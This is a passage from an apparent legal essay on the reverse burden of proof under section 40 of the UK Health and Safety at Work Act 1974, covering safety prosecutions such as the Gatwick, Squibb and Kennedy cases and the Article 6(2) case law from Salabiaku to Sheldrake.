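In May 2000 a passenger was riding through Gatwick's North Terminal on a buggy for disabled people when a fire door, normally held open by a magnetic catch, began to close. She put out her hand to push it away, and a screw sticking out about 3 mm from the door caught her ring and stripped the skin from her finger. An inspector from Crawley Borough Council prosecuted the airport under section 3. The district judge dismissed the charge before hearing any defence evidence, because nobody had proved why the door closed or that the screw caused the injury. In *Smith v Gatwick Airport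 Ltd* (2003), Mr Justice Harrison reversed that decision in the High Court. He thought the cause was an "irresistible inference" from the facts, and he sent the case back so that the airport could answer it.

The airport had evidence that it had taken precautions. A contractor inspected its roughly 2,000 doors every six months, following a British Standard, and had last inspected these ones on 4 March. The buggy carried a warning to keep hands inside, and the driver said he had repeated it to his passengers at least three times. But the inspector had required the airport to hand over its fault reports, which recorded four faults between February and April. Two of the reports described a damaged fire door, in the set that Mrs Patel went through, that the magnet was not holding properly. One was dated 6 March, two days after the contractor's inspection.

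Both sides accepted that these reports were relevant only to reasonable practicability. The prosecutor could therefore prove the risk without the reports, and the airport would then have to explain why it had not done more once it had them. The airport also argued that the prosecutor first had to produce some evidence that more was reasonably practicable. Harrison doubted this but did not need to decide it, and *Chargot* later supported his doubt. He left the district judge to decide whether the airport had done enough.

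### Squibb and the asbestos survey

In 2012 Squibb Group, a demolition company, was a subcontractor on the refurbishment of a school in Waltham Forest, London. A survey the year before had found some asbestos, and contractors had removed it. Squibb did part of the demolition in the Easter holidays and started again on 23 July. The next day one of its employees looked above a suspended ceiling and found a large clump of asbestos. A new survey found that it had been sprayed on ceilings throughout the school, including in areas Squibb had already demolished.

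The main contractor, Balfour Beatty, and the project manager pleaded guilty. Squibb went to trial on one charge under section 2, which covers employees, and one under section 3, which covers everyone else. According to Crimeline's *Squibb Group Limited* (2019), a summary of the later appeal, Squibb did not dispute that the work had exposed its employees and others, including school staff and children, to asbestos. The jury therefore only had to decide whether Squibb had proved that it did everything reasonably practicable.

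Squibb argued that Balfour Beatty had assured it that all the asbestos was gone. It also called expert evidence that a reader would reasonably have understood the original survey report to cover every relevant area. The prosecution replied that Squibb should have obtained and studied the report before starting work, because its caveats would have shown that the survey was inadequate. The two sides disagreed about a table on page 17, which the prosecution read as a list of places the surveyors had not got into. Squibb's expert could say how a careful contractor might have read the table, but Squibb had not reviewed the report at the time and had relied on what other people told it. The trial judge later described this as "false and lazy assumptions".

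The jury convicted Squibb on the section 2 charge and acquitted it on the section 3 charge. Neither side disputed the exposure, so the acquittal must mean that the jurors thought Squibb had met its burden of proof for the staff and children. Squibb had worked in the school holidays, shut off access and hung plastic sheeting to contain the dust.

On appeal, Squibb argued that the verdicts were inconsistent because the prosecution had said that the same step, reading the report, would have protected everyone. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Squibb's employees did the demolition and cleared the rubble, so the jury could find that they faced a much higher risk and that Squibb had to do more for them. Jurors give no reasons, so this explanation is the court's reconstruction. It is somewhat unsatisfying, because reading a report takes the same effort whoever benefits, but the court only had to find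 a rational basis for the two verdicts.

Expert evidence helped Squibb more at sentencing. Its expert estimated that if 100,000 people had the same exposure as Squibb's employees, about 90 would die. The prosecution called no expert in reply, but the judge still found a medium likelihood of harm. The Court of Appeal said that this was a scientific question and that he should have used the best available evidence. It found that the likelihood was low and cut the fine from £400,000 to £190,000. A defendant can use the same kind of estimate at trial, because the jury has to weigh the size of the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it.

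### How prosecutors attack the evidence

A risk assessment is the most direct evidence that an employer weighed a risk against the cost of reducing it, which the National Coal Board could not show it had done in *Edwards*. The prosecution's simplest objection is that the assessment came too late. Cambridgeshire County Council ran buses at speed on a concrete track beside paths for walkers and cyclists. According to Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions*, the council did not assess the risks until 2016, several years after the busway opened and a year after someone had died on it. The council pleaded guilty, and in April 2025 the court fined it £6 million.

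A prosecutor can also accept that the assessment existed and attack its contents. The UK Supreme Court's civil judgment in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016) gives the best account of how to do this. Miss Kennedy, a home carer, slipped on an icy path on her way to a client and injured her wrist. Her employer's 2005 assessment had rated the risk of such falls "tolerable" on the basis that harm was "highly unlikely". Yet carers had reported an average of four of these accidents a year, and there were 16 in 2010. In cross-examination, the manager who wrote the assessment agreed it was "a dead cert" that someone would fall. She still maintained that telling staff to wear suitable footwear was all that was reasonably practicable, but admitted that nobody had considered anything else.

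Miss Kennedy's expert, a former factory inspector, described an alternative. Footwear attachments that grip the ice had been on sale for years at a modest cost. Royal Mail and several councils gave them to staff, and HSE advised employers to find out what footwear similar businesses used. He also cited an American study in which elderly people who wore one brand fell 90% less often. The trial judge accepted his evidence. The Scottish appeal judges said that the trial judge should not have heard much of it, because health and safety was not a recognised body of expertise, but the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. An employer that has never considered an alternative has little evidence to rebut testimony like this.

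Training records can be challenged on a different ground, that the training changed nothing. In *Kennedy* the employer had an induction programme and a booklet on hazards, but it did not say what safe footwear was and nobody checked what carers wore. *Safer, Not Necessarily Safe* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Brabners, says that policies and training records are largely irrelevant unless the employer puts them into practice.

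Supervision matters because employees develop habits that their managers never approved. Albion Chambers' *Health & Safety bulletin* (2010) describes *R v Gateway Foodmarkets Ltd* (1997), in which a store manager had a habit of fixing a troublesome lift himself. He went up to the lift control room, where contractors had left a trap door open, and fell to his death. The company said it had not known about the practice. The Court of Appeal held that it was in breach unless all reasonable precautions had been taken "by the company or on its behalf", so proving that head office did not know was not enough. The judges left open the rare case where an employee acted entirely on his own account and nobody else had failed to take a precaution.

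Following an industry standard helps a defendant, as the British Standard might have helped the airport, but ignoring published advice hurts its case. HSE's *Police force fined after student officer hit by car on Christmas Eve* describes how a passing car hit a 22-year-old officer on an unlit bend in 2023. The National Police Chiefs' Council had sent every force road safety recommendations in June 2021. After the accident the force, West Mercia Police, revised its risk assessments, equipment and training, and the HSE inspector said that it should have done so before. The force pleaded guilty, so no court tested that argument. A defendant could answer that later improvements prove only that they were possible, since the accident may have revealed a risk that nobody could have assessed before.

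Prosecutors can make these points before the defence presents its case. HSE's guide for its enforcement staff recommends "advance rebuttal", which means calling evidence during the prosecution's own case on what the defendant could reasonably have done. HSE warns that the chance may be lost once that case has closed. The evidence can come from experts, official or industry guidance, or what other firms usually do. The public version of the guide is an archived copy that HSE has not updated since November 2021, but nothing that has changed since then affects the advice.

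Defendants can start making their case early too. The Albion Chambers barristers recommend taking a numbered file of documents to the interview with HSE, such as risk assessments from other areas and the results of earlier inspections, in the hope of avoiding a charge. They also suggest photographs of updated procedures, which seems risky after West Mercia. Delay can be a serious problem, because a defendant that loses a document or a witness may be unable to prove its case, whereas an ordinary defendant would only need to raise a doubt.

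### Working out the cost

A company can defend itself by proving that a precaution, such as a guard, was too expensive for the risk it would remove, but not by proving that the company was short of money. In *R v Howe and Son (Engineers) Ltd*, the Court of Appeal said that a company's size and financial strength cannot affect the degree of care it must take, because otherwise people who work for small firms would be in more danger.

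A firm might have a metal press that will run for another ten years, and have taken every precaution except a £60,000 enclosure that would remove the remaining risk of a fatal accident. To compare that cost with the risk, the firm needs to value the risk in money. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor writing in SHP, valued preventing one death at £1.5 million, the Department for Transport's figure at the time. If the chance of a death is one in 500 a year, it is about one in 50 over ten years, so removing the risk is worth £1.5 million divided by 50, or £30,000, which is half the cost of the enclosure.

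Now suppose that the experts disagree about the chance of a death. All these figures are invented apart from the £1.5 million.

| Chance of a death each year | Value of the risk over ten years | Cost of the enclosure compared with that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (prosecution expert) | £150,000 | 0.4 times |
| 1 in 500 | £30,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in 2,500 (defence expert) | £6,000 | 10 times |

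On the prosecution expert's estimate, the firm should have bought the enclosure under any test. On the defence expert's estimate, the firm has a reasonable argument that the cost was grossly disproportionate. In the middle row, a plain cost-benefit test would excuse the firm, but the gross disproportion test might not. Neither HSE's guide nor Asquith's judgment in *Edwards* gives the multiple at which cost becomes grossly disproportionate to benefit.

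The firm would be in a stronger position if it had already taken the cheap precautions. Suppose the middle estimate is right and the firm had fitted a £5,000 sensor that removed three-quarters of the risk. The enclosure would then remove only £7,500 worth of risk and cost eight times that. Section 40 is about doing "more than was in fact done", so the comparison starts from what the firm had already done.

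Elliott and Appleby argue that gross disproportion is too strict a test for a crime. The test comes from a civil case, and they point out that Lord Justice Asquith accepted there was not enough evidence in that case to do the calculation. They also say that three of the House of Lords judges in *Marshall v Gotham* preferred an earlier test, which asked only whether the cost was disproportionate. They think a conviction should require a worse failure than a claim for damages. They suggest making it a crime to leave out a precaution only if it costs less than about £500,000 for each death it would prevent.

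That would be a big change. Even on the prosecution expert's estimate of £600,000 per death prevented, the firm would commit no crime by leaving out the enclosure, although it costs less than half of what the reduction in risk is worth. They also assume that the prosecution must prove the failure beyond reasonable doubt, which section 40 does not require. Their claim that the appeal courts have not given clear guidance on the test is better supported.

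### What the burden changes

Let *q* be the probability that jurors assign, at the end of the trial, to nothing more having been reasonably practicable. For illustration, assume that they are "sure" of something when they think it at least 95% likely, though judges do not give jurors a percentage. Assume too that the prosecution has proved the rest of its case.

Here *q* is the probability jurors assign to the claim that nothing more was reasonably practicable. If the prosecution also had to prove that more was reasonably practicable, jurors would have to be sure of it, so they could convict only if *q* was below 0.05. Under section 40 the defendant has to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable, so jurors should convict unless *q* is above 0.5.

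| *q* | Prosecution has the burden | Section 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Convict | Convict |
| 0.30 | Acquit | Convict |
| 0.50 | Acquit | Convict |
| 0.70 | Acquit | Acquit |

The burden therefore matters when *q* is between 0.05 and 0.5, a wide range, and makes no difference when the evidence is strong either way. Suppose that juries in 100 trials all settled on 0.3, and that this estimate was accurate. Under section 40 they would convict all 100 defendants, about 30 of whom had done everything reasonably practicable. With the burden on the prosecution they would acquit all 100, including about 70 who had not. The verdict in *Squibb* does not show whether the jury would have been sure that the company should have done more.

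The word "more" makes the defendant's task harder when there are several possible precautions. If a firm convinces the jurors that each of five precautions was 85% likely to have been impracticable, and the five questions are independent, the chance that all five were impracticable is 0.85 to the fifth power, or about 0.44. That is below one half, so the defence fails despite a strong answer on each precaution. With four precautions the figure is about 0.52, and the defence would succeed. Juries do not do this arithmetic, and the answers are rarely independent, but the example explains why a defendant wants to know in advance which precautions the prosecutor has in mind.

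### How often defendants try

HSE's latest yearly figures, from its annual meeting on 28 July 2026, are 250 prosecutions, an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines, according to the law firm Gordons' note *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). In 2024/25 HSE completed 246 prosecutions with a 96% conviction rate. It used to prosecute more often, with 361 cases in 2018/19, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*.

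Most of these cases never reach the question of what was reasonably practicable. HMCPSI's *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025), a report by the inspectorate for the Crown Prosecution Service, reports that HSE brings about 300 prosecutions a year and that 95% end in early guilty pleas. At that rate, only about a dozen of the latest 250 would have gone any further, but an 88% conviction rate implies that about 30 ended without a conviction. Either a smaller share of defendants pleaded guilty in the latest year or cases were counted differently for the two figures. Some of the 30 may also have failed for reasons unconnected with section 40, as the prosecution did in *Porter*.

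Section 40 is only one of the reasons defendants plead guilty. HSE's lawyers, who took over the decision to prosecute from its inspectors in 2022, must see a realistic prospect of conviction, and many of the cases follow a death or serious injury. Having to prove its own case gives a company a further reason to plead guilty. Few juries hear evidence about reasonable practicability, so it is hard to predict what will persuade one.

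### Appeals against notices

HSE serves far more notices than it brings prosecutions. In 2024/25 it served over 4,400 notices, of which about 3,200 were improvement notices, which require a duty-holder to put something right, and 1,200 prohibition notices, which stop an activity. A duty-holder can appeal to an employment tribunal, normally within 21 days, according to HSE's *Notice of appeal*.

Section 40 does not apply to these appeals, because it covers only "proceedings for an offence". In *TMF Dordon Ltd v Mr A Nayar*, the Employment Tribunal said that an inspector who believed a company was breaching sections 2 and 3 had to show the alleged breaches. Whether that includes showing that more was reasonably practicable is still open to argument. An employer can say that it does, because *HTM* treats reasonable practicability as part of the duty. An inspector can reply that the employer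 has the figures and should produce them.

The point arises mainly with improvement notices, which require the inspector to believe that someone is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again. For a prohibition notice, the inspector need only believe that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury, as Compass Chambers' *Appeals against Improvement and Prohibition Notices* explains. No offence is needed, so an inspector can stop dangerous work without first working out what the employer should have done. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but not normally a prohibition notice.

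The tribunal can cancel, confirm or change a notice, and can order one side to pay the other's costs, according to Local Government Lawyer. Inspectors sometimes lose, as in *TNT UK Ltd v Zahir Agha*, where the Employment Tribunal sat for four days in June 2017 and cancelled two improvement notices issued against the delivery company in April 2016, one of them by consent.

Appealing can still count against a duty-holder. Cambridgeshire County Council appealed against HSE's enforcement action over its busway, and there were more deaths and serious injuries during the appeal. When the case ended in the £6 million fine, HSE criticised the council for appealing when it should have been dealing with the risks.

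## The test for reverse burdens under Article 6(2), from Salabiaku to Sheldrake

A defendant that cannot meet the burden under section 40 can still argue that the burden itself breaches the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges in Strasbourg and London developed the test for that argument between 1988 and 2004, in cases about a trunk of cannabis, bootleg CDs, drink-driving and terrorism.

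### Salabiaku and Lord Hope's three questions

On 28 July 1979 Amosi Salabiaku went to Roissy airport, near Paris, to collect a parcel that he expected to contain African food. He could not find it, and an airline official pointed out a padlocked trunk with an Air Zaïre ticket but no name. According to the judgment in *Salabiaku v France* (1988), police officers were watching the trunk, and on their advice the official suggested that Salabiaku leave it, hinting that it might contain prohibited goods. He took the trunk, which held a large quantity of cannabis.

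A French court convicted Salabiaku of importing drugs and of a separate customs offence of smuggling, and sentenced him to two years in prison, a fine and a ban on living in France. In February 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal set aside the drugs conviction but upheld the customs one, which left him with a fine. The customs code presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was guilty of smuggling unless they proved something like an event beyond their control or an unavoidable error.

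Salabiaku complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and lost. The court held that Article 6(2) allows presumptions of fact and law, provided that states keep them within reasonable limits that reflect how much is at stake and leave the accused able to defend himself. The French judges had considered the evidence, including the official's warning, rather than applying the presumption automatically, and had concluded that Salabiaku could have checked the trunk before he claimed it.

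The Strasbourg formula gives no way to tell a reasonable limit from an unreasonable one. The House of Lords first discussed the problem in *R v DPP, ex parte Kebilene* (1999), a year before the Human Rights Act took effect. Prosecutors had charged several Algerian men under anti-terrorism legislation with possessing articles in circumstances that raised a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. The maximum sentence was ten years, and a defendant could escape conviction by proving that he did not have the articles for that purpose. The men argued that this burden breached Article 6(2) and challenged the decision of the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) to let the case go ahead. The Lords held that the courts could not review the decision on that ground, so they did not have to rule on the burden of proof.

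Lord Hope nevertheless adopted three questions suggested by counsel, David Pannick QC, which the Court of Appeal quoted in full in *R v Matthews* (2003). What does the prosecution have to prove before the burden moves? Is the point difficult for the accused to prove, or is it something within his knowledge? What threat to society is the provision meant to combat? Lord Hope added the words "or to which he readily has access" to the second question. This matters for companies, because a large company's records may contain facts that none of its managers knows.

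### Lambert and the drugs courier

In *R v Lambert* (2001) the Lords considered an offence with a much heavier penalty. A jury had convicted the defendant in April 1999 of possessing two kilograms of cocaine with intent to supply it, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution had to prove that he had the drugs and knew that the package contained something. Section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 then required him to prove that he did not know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it contained a controlled drug.

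A majority held that the Human Rights Act did not apply to trials held before it came into force, so Lambert's appeal failed regardless of the judges' views on section 28. Those views were therefore "obiter", meaning that the court did not need them for its decision and they do not strictly bind later courts. Lords Steyn, Hope and Clyde thought that a legal burden would breach Article 6(2), so they read "prove" in section 28 as "give sufficient evidence". Lord Slynn was inclined to agree with them about the legal burden.

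The life sentence clearly influenced these judges, as the Court of Appeal pointed out in *Matthews*. So did the possibility that somebody had tricked the defendant into carrying the package. Lord Steyn observed that a jury that thought his account equally likely to be true or false would have to convict him. The majority also thought an evidential burden would serve the purpose of the 1971 Act well enough, since a defendant would still have to produce some evidence of his ignorance before the prosecution had to disprove it.

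Lord Hutton disagreed because he thought guilty couriers would escape too easily if the prosecution had to disprove their ignorance beyond reasonable doubt, and that innocent ones could satisfy a jury on the balance of probabilities. He said it was not unprincipled "to have regard to practical realities". The judges were divided over whether it is worse to convict innocent couriers or to acquit guilty ones. The answer depends partly on how many couriers are telling the truth, and neither side had figures on that.

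Lord Steyn also thought it should matter little whether Parliament had put the disputed point in the definition of the offence or in a defence, because the choice can be a matter of drafting. Glover (2006), in *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*, illustrates this with an old example. "All animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "All animals which are not gorillas have four legs". If Steyn was right, an employer gains little under Article 6(2) from the ruling in *HTM* that reasonable practicability is part of the duty and not a defence, because the employer's guilt depends on reasonable practicability either way.

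Courts did not take *Lambert* to rule out every reverse burden in a serious offence. In November 2000, police found a knife in Mark Matthews's jacket. He said he had taken it to a friend's flat to cut some lino, found her out, and was on his way back. The friend confirmed the arrangement but said he had never arrived. The offence carried up to two years in prison, and he had to prove that he had a good reason for carrying the knife. The jury convicted him by ten to two, and he received 60 hours of community service.

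The Court of Appeal kept the legal burden in *Matthews*, following *Lynch v DPP*, an earlier High Court decision on the same offence. Lord Justice Pill had explained in *Lynch* that the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew he had the knife, so he is unlike a courier with a sealed package. The defendant also knows why he was carrying it, and the public has a strong interest in people not carrying knives without good reason. Pill gave "some, though limited, weight" to the lower maximum sentence. He called the offence "truly criminal", so a reverse burden can survive outside the regulatory offences that lawyers usually associate it with.

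Pill also expected the burden of proof to rarely decide such cases, because the court has to make a value judgment about whether the reason was good. The same is partly true of section 40. Jurors who agree on what a guard would have cost and how much risk it would have removed still have to judge whether the cost was grossly disproportionate, and knowing who has the burden may not help them much.

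### Johnstone and the bootleg CDs

In October 1997 Robert Johnstone posted 519 compact discs to the wrong address. The recipient told a record company, and police searched Johnstone's home and seized about 500 more discs and cassettes. Most were bootlegs, unauthorised recordings of concerts, labelled with the performers' names. Leading performers register their names as trade marks, so prosecutors charged him under section 92 of the Trade Marks Act 1994, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The section gave the accused a defence if he could "show that he believed on reasonable grounds" (quoted by CMS) that he was not infringing a registered trade mark.

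The Court of Appeal held in January 2002 that this burden was only evidential, according to LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. That November, it held in a different counterfeiting case that the burden was legal. The House of Lords preferred the second view in *R v Johnstone* (2003). According to Maitland Chambers' *R v Robert Alexander Johnstone & Ors (2003)*, this was again obiter, because the Lords decided the appeal on a different point about what counts as using a trade mark.

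Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech in the House of Lords, began by noting that counterfeit and pirated goods made up between 5% and 7% of world trade and cost the British economy an estimated £9 billion a year. According to Mondaq, the court upheld the legal burden mainly because combating counterfeiting is important and difficult. Lord Nicholls also relied on the fact that traders know fakes are common, and know what checks they made and what they believed. Their suppliers are unlikely to help investigators, so prosecutors would bring fewer cases if they had to prove dishonesty.

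In *Johnstone*, Lord Nicholls accepted that a heavier punishment requires more compelling reasons for a reverse burden. He found the reasons compelling enough even though the maximum sentence was ten years and the harm was mainly financial. *Lambert* and *Johnstone* are hard to reconcile if the test is the seriousness of the social problem, since cocaine is a more serious problem than counterfeit CDs. They are easier to reconcile if the test is the defendant's position, because a trader can check his stock and keep a record of his checks, while a courier with a sealed package may have only his word.

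### Drink-driving and terrorism decided together

On 14 October 2004 the House of Lords decided two appeals it had heard together, *Sheldrake v DPP* and *Attorney General's Reference No 4 of 2002*. It kept the legal burden in the first and read it down in the second.

Magistrates convicted Sheldrake of being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit, an offence that did not require him to be driving and carried a maximum of three months in prison. Section 5(2) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 gave him a defence if he proved that there was no likelihood of his driving while still over the limit. The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, thought the likelihood of driving was the essence of the offence, so it read the burden down to an evidential one. The Lords unanimously restored the legal burden.

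Lord Bingham relied partly on the history of the offence. Parliament made it a crime to be drunk in charge of a carriage, horse, cattle or steam engine in 1872, and did the same for motor vehicles in 1930. It added the defence about the likelihood of driving only in 1956. He concluded that the likelihood of driving had never been an ingredient of the offence, so making the defendant disprove it might not interfere with the presumption of innocence at all. If it did, he found the interference proportionate. According to Oxford University Press's summary, this was because the rule aimed to prevent death, injury and damage, and the defendant was best placed to know whether he was going to drive. Lord Carswell added that a drinker "should take steps to put it out of his power to drive".

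Glover welcomed the result but thought the Lords should have given a fuller answer to the Divisional Court's argument about the essence of the offence. That criticism seems fair. The history explains why the defence has its own subsection, but a rule's age does not show that people who had no prospect of driving deserve to be convicted.

The man in the second appeal, known as A, was charged under section 11 of the Terrorism Act 2000 with belonging, or professing to belong, to a banned organisation, an offence that then carried a maximum sentence of ten years. He had a defence if he could prove that the organisation was not banned when he last joined it or began to profess membership, and that he had taken no part in its activities while it was banned. The Lords held, by three votes to two, that this burden was only evidential.

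*Evidential or legal burdens on the defence* (2004), a case note from New Zealand, sets out Lord Bingham's reasons. The offence was wide enough to catch people who had done nothing blameworthy, such as someone who joined when membership was lawful and had done nothing since. Proving inactivity might be "all but impossible", because terrorist organisations keep no minutes and other members would be unlikely to come forward. A jury would also be unlikely to believe A, who had arrived as a stowaway and described himself sometimes as Palestinian and sometimes as Jordanian. An immigration adjudicator thought he was Moroccan, and the trial judge thought he might well be a fantasist.

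Bingham gave other reasons. If the defence failed, the court would have no discretion to acquit, and the possible sentence was severe. Security concerns did not excuse a state from basic fairness. He gave little weight to the rule that the DPP must consent to a prosecution, so a promise that prosecutors will use a harsh provision sparingly does not make it compatible with Article 6(2). The point about discretion cannot count for much by itself, since it applies to every reverse legal burden, including section 40.

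### The factors side by side

In *Sheldrake*, Lord Bingham's summary of the Strasbourg cases covers the defendant's opportunity to rebut the presumption, the court's power to assess the evidence, the importance of what is at stake, and the difficulty a prosecutor would face without the presumption. The table below combines his summary with Lord Hope's questions and the reasons judges gave in each case. Judges do not grade the factors as the table does, and some entries are arguable, especially those on the risk of convicting blameless people.

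| Case | What the prosecution proves | Maximum sentence | Ease of proof for the defendant | Danger to the public | Risk of convicting blameless people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salabiaku* | Possession of smuggled goods | Fine (the penalty he was left with) | Moderate: he could have checked the trunk | Smuggling, here of drugs | Moderate | Presumption allowed |
| *Kebilene* | Possession in suspicious circumstances | Ten years | Moderate: depends on his own purpose | Terrorism | Moderate | Not decided |
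| *Lambert* | Possession of a package containing drugs | Life | Hard for a courier who was tricked | Drug trafficking | High | Evidential burden (obiter) |
| *Matthews* | Knowing possession of a knife | Two years | Fairly easy: his own reason | Knife crime | Low | Legal burden |
| *Johnstone* | Unauthorised use of a trade mark | Ten years | Fairly easy: his own belief and checks | Counterfeiting | Moderate | Legal burden (obiter) |
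| *Sheldrake* | In charge of a car while over the limit | Three months | Easy: his own plans | Deaths and injuries on the road | Low | Legal burden |
| *Reference No 4* | Membership, or a claim to membership | Ten years | All but impossible in part | Terrorism | High | Evidential burden |

A serious danger to the public gives Parliament a legitimate reason to act, but the court must still ask whether Parliament needed to impose a legal burden. The Lords read down the terrorism provision but not those on drink-driving or bootlegs, even though terrorism is at least as grave as drink-driving and far graver than selling bootlegs.

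*Johnstone* and *Reference No 4* reached different results, although both offences carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The cases differ on whether an innocent defendant could realistically prove his innocence, and on how much blameworthy conduct the prosecution had to prove first. A trader in counterfeit goods had at least dealt in them commercially, whereas a man charged with belonging to a banned organisation might have joined it lawfully before the ban.

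When Parliament creates a new offence, it can choose how much the prosecution must prove and how severe the maximum sentence is. It has less control over how easily defendants can prove their case, although it can help them by requiring them to keep the relevant records from the start. If a duty is easy to meet but compliance is hard to prove afterwards, a reverse burden would be at risk under the reasoning in *Reference No 4*, however serious the harm the duty was meant to prevent.

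### How far judges should defer to Parliament

Judges can agree on all these factors and still disagree about how much respect to give Parliament's choice. In *Lambert*, the Court of Appeal said in 2000 that courts should show "a degree of deference" to Parliament's view, according to the Law Gazette. When the case reached the Lords, Lord Steyn stressed instead that any interference with the presumption of innocence must be justified and go no further than necessary. In *Johnstone*, Lord Nicholls described the court's role as one of review. He said that a court should differ from Parliament only when it was apparent that Parliament had attached too little importance to the presumption.

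Suppose a judge thinks an evidential burden would probably have worked as well as a legal one, but can see why Parliament preferred the legal one. The judge should read the provision down on Lord Steyn's approach, but would leave it alone on Lord Nicholls's, because a reasonable preference by Parliament does not show that it neglected the presumption of innocence. Most disputed provisions are probably of this kind, since Parliament rarely creates a reverse burden for no reason.

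The Court of Appeal tried to settle the matter on 29 April 2004 in *Attorney General's Reference No 1 of 2004*. Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, led a panel of five judges instead of the usual three. Law Gazette's *Practice-statutory defence* reports that they heard the reference, four appeals on preliminary rulings and an appeal against conviction, all involving statutes that purported to make the defendant prove something.

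The judges thought that the approaches in *Lambert* and *Johnstone* differed significantly, and told lower courts to follow *Johnstone* where the two conflicted. Courts were also to strongly discourage lawyers from citing any authority except *Johnstone* and the judges' own guidance, and to assume that Parliament would not have made an exception to the ordinary rule without good reason. This would have made trials simpler, but it would also have given an obiter passage in *Johnstone* priority over one in *Lambert* only because it came later.

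The guidance lasted less than six months in that form. In *Sheldrake*, Lord Bingham said that *Johnstone* had not replaced *Lambert* and that the cases differed in emphasis because they dealt with different subjects. He agreed with Lord Nicholls that a court does not decide for itself whether a reverse burden is a good idea. But he doubted the assumption that Parliament had a good reason for imposing one, because it might lead a court to give too much weight to the statute and too little to the presumption of innocence. He said that no "rule of thumb" could settle whether a burden was justified, and that a court had to examine the particular provision as applied in the particular case.

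The academic lawyer Andrew Ashworth also criticised the deference in *Johnstone*, pointing out that there was little evidence that Parliament had considered the presumption of innocence when it created reverse burdens before the Human Rights Act. Glover replied that, for drink-driving, the debates and press reports of the 1950s show that Parliament added the defence deliberately, after public disquiet about the old offence.

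Section 40 is in a similar position. Harold Walker's answer in 1975 shows that the government had meant defendants to bear the burden and had a reason for it. But he gave it after Parliament had passed the 1974 Act, and he did not mention the presumption of innocence. For a new offence, ministers could explain to Parliament in advance why an evidential burden would not be enough, and a court could take that explanation into account.

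### Where the test stands now

Fitzpatrick (2005), in *Reverse Burden and Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights*, concluded that anyone arguing about a reverse burden must now start with *Sheldrake*. It remains the starting point, and *Blackstone's Criminal Practice 2025*, a standard handbook for criminal courts, still cites it on the burden of proof, according to ICLR's *Attorney General's Reference (No 4 of 2002)*. But *The Burden of Proof Unresolved* (2005), a comment in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, called the answers in the two appeals "rather unsatisfactory".

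The Lords made the test flexible but hard to predict. A lawyer can be fairly confident of the outcome when the accused can easily prove the defence and the sentence is short, or when nobody could prove the defence and the sentence is long. Section 40 is less clear-cut. The prosecution has to prove a real risk, and the company usually has the records, but the point the company must prove is central to its guilt and may involve disputed expert evidence. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld section 40 in *Davies*, before *Sheldrake*, and the Lords approved that decision in *Chargot*, four years after *Sheldrake*.

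The European Court of Human Rights has kept to the formula in *Salabiaku*. *Presumption of innocence* (2025), a summary that the court's Registry maintains, repeats that states must confine presumptions within reasonable limits. It adds that the means they use must be reasonably proportionate to a legitimate aim, citing cases as recent as *Busuttil v Malta* (2021). The summary does not bind the court.

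Two other points in the 2025 summary bear on section 40. First, the burden may shift to the defence once the prosecution has made out a prima facie case, which fits well with Lord Hope's account of section 40 in *Chargot*. Second, a court may breach the presumption of innocence by placing an "unattainable burden of proof" on the accused. One case cited for this is *Nemtsov v Russia* (2014), where judges accepted the police account of a politician's arrest at a demonstration and dismissed his witnesses' evidence. The case did not concern workplace safety, but an employer could make a similar complaint if a court rejected every kind of evidence the employer might have used to show that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

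## The Court of Appeal's reasons in Davies v HSE, and the prison sentences added in 2008

For most of 2002 it was unclear whether section 40 was compatible with the Human Rights Act. In *Lambert*, a year earlier, most of the Law Lords had thought that placing a legal burden of proof on a drugs courier would breach the presumption of innocence. Defence lawyers made the same argument about safety offences, and Crown Court judges disagreed about it. Crown Court rulings do not bind other judges, so an employer's burden of proof depended on which judge tried the case.

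Judge Robertshaw accepted the argument in HSE's prosecution of Klockner Moeller Limited under section 6 of the 1974 Act, which puts duties on those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. According to CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*, he ruled on 17 May 2002, before the trial, that the company only had to "give sufficient evidence to raise the issue" of reasonable practicability.

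Robertshaw began with the wording of the offence. Section 6 makes failing to take reasonably practicable steps the substance of the offence, rather than creating an offence and then adding a special defence such as "reasonable excuse". Without section 40, the prosecution would have to prove that failure. If the company had to disprove it, he thought, HSE would have little left to prove except formal matters that nobody disputed, and the company would have to establish its own innocence.

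He then found no pressing social need for such a rule. HSE had already set out in some detail the steps it thought would have prevented the accident, and he saw no injustice in making it prove what it alleged.

Robertshaw would have kept the reverse burden in civil claims, because he thought different rules should govern punishment and compensation. In *Nimmo*, Lord Reid could not see how the burden on an essential element of the offence could differ between a civil claim and a prosecution. But he was writing before the Human Rights Act, which gives an accused person a protection that a civil defendant does not have.

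HSE intended to appeal. CMS expected that if the ruling stood, HSE would have to prepare and disclose more evidence in every case. It also warned defendants not to expect too much, because no court had yet decided how much evidence would be enough to raise the issue.

### The reversing JCB

The Court of Appeal answered the question on 18 December 2002 in a different case. David Janway Davies ran a plant hire firm. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, he told a self-employed subcontractor that there was no more work for him and he could go home. Davies then shouted to an employee to bring a JCB, a mechanical digger, to the workshop and park it close to the truck Davies was working on. The employee reversed the JCB with a restricted rear view and crushed the subcontractor to death between the two vehicles.

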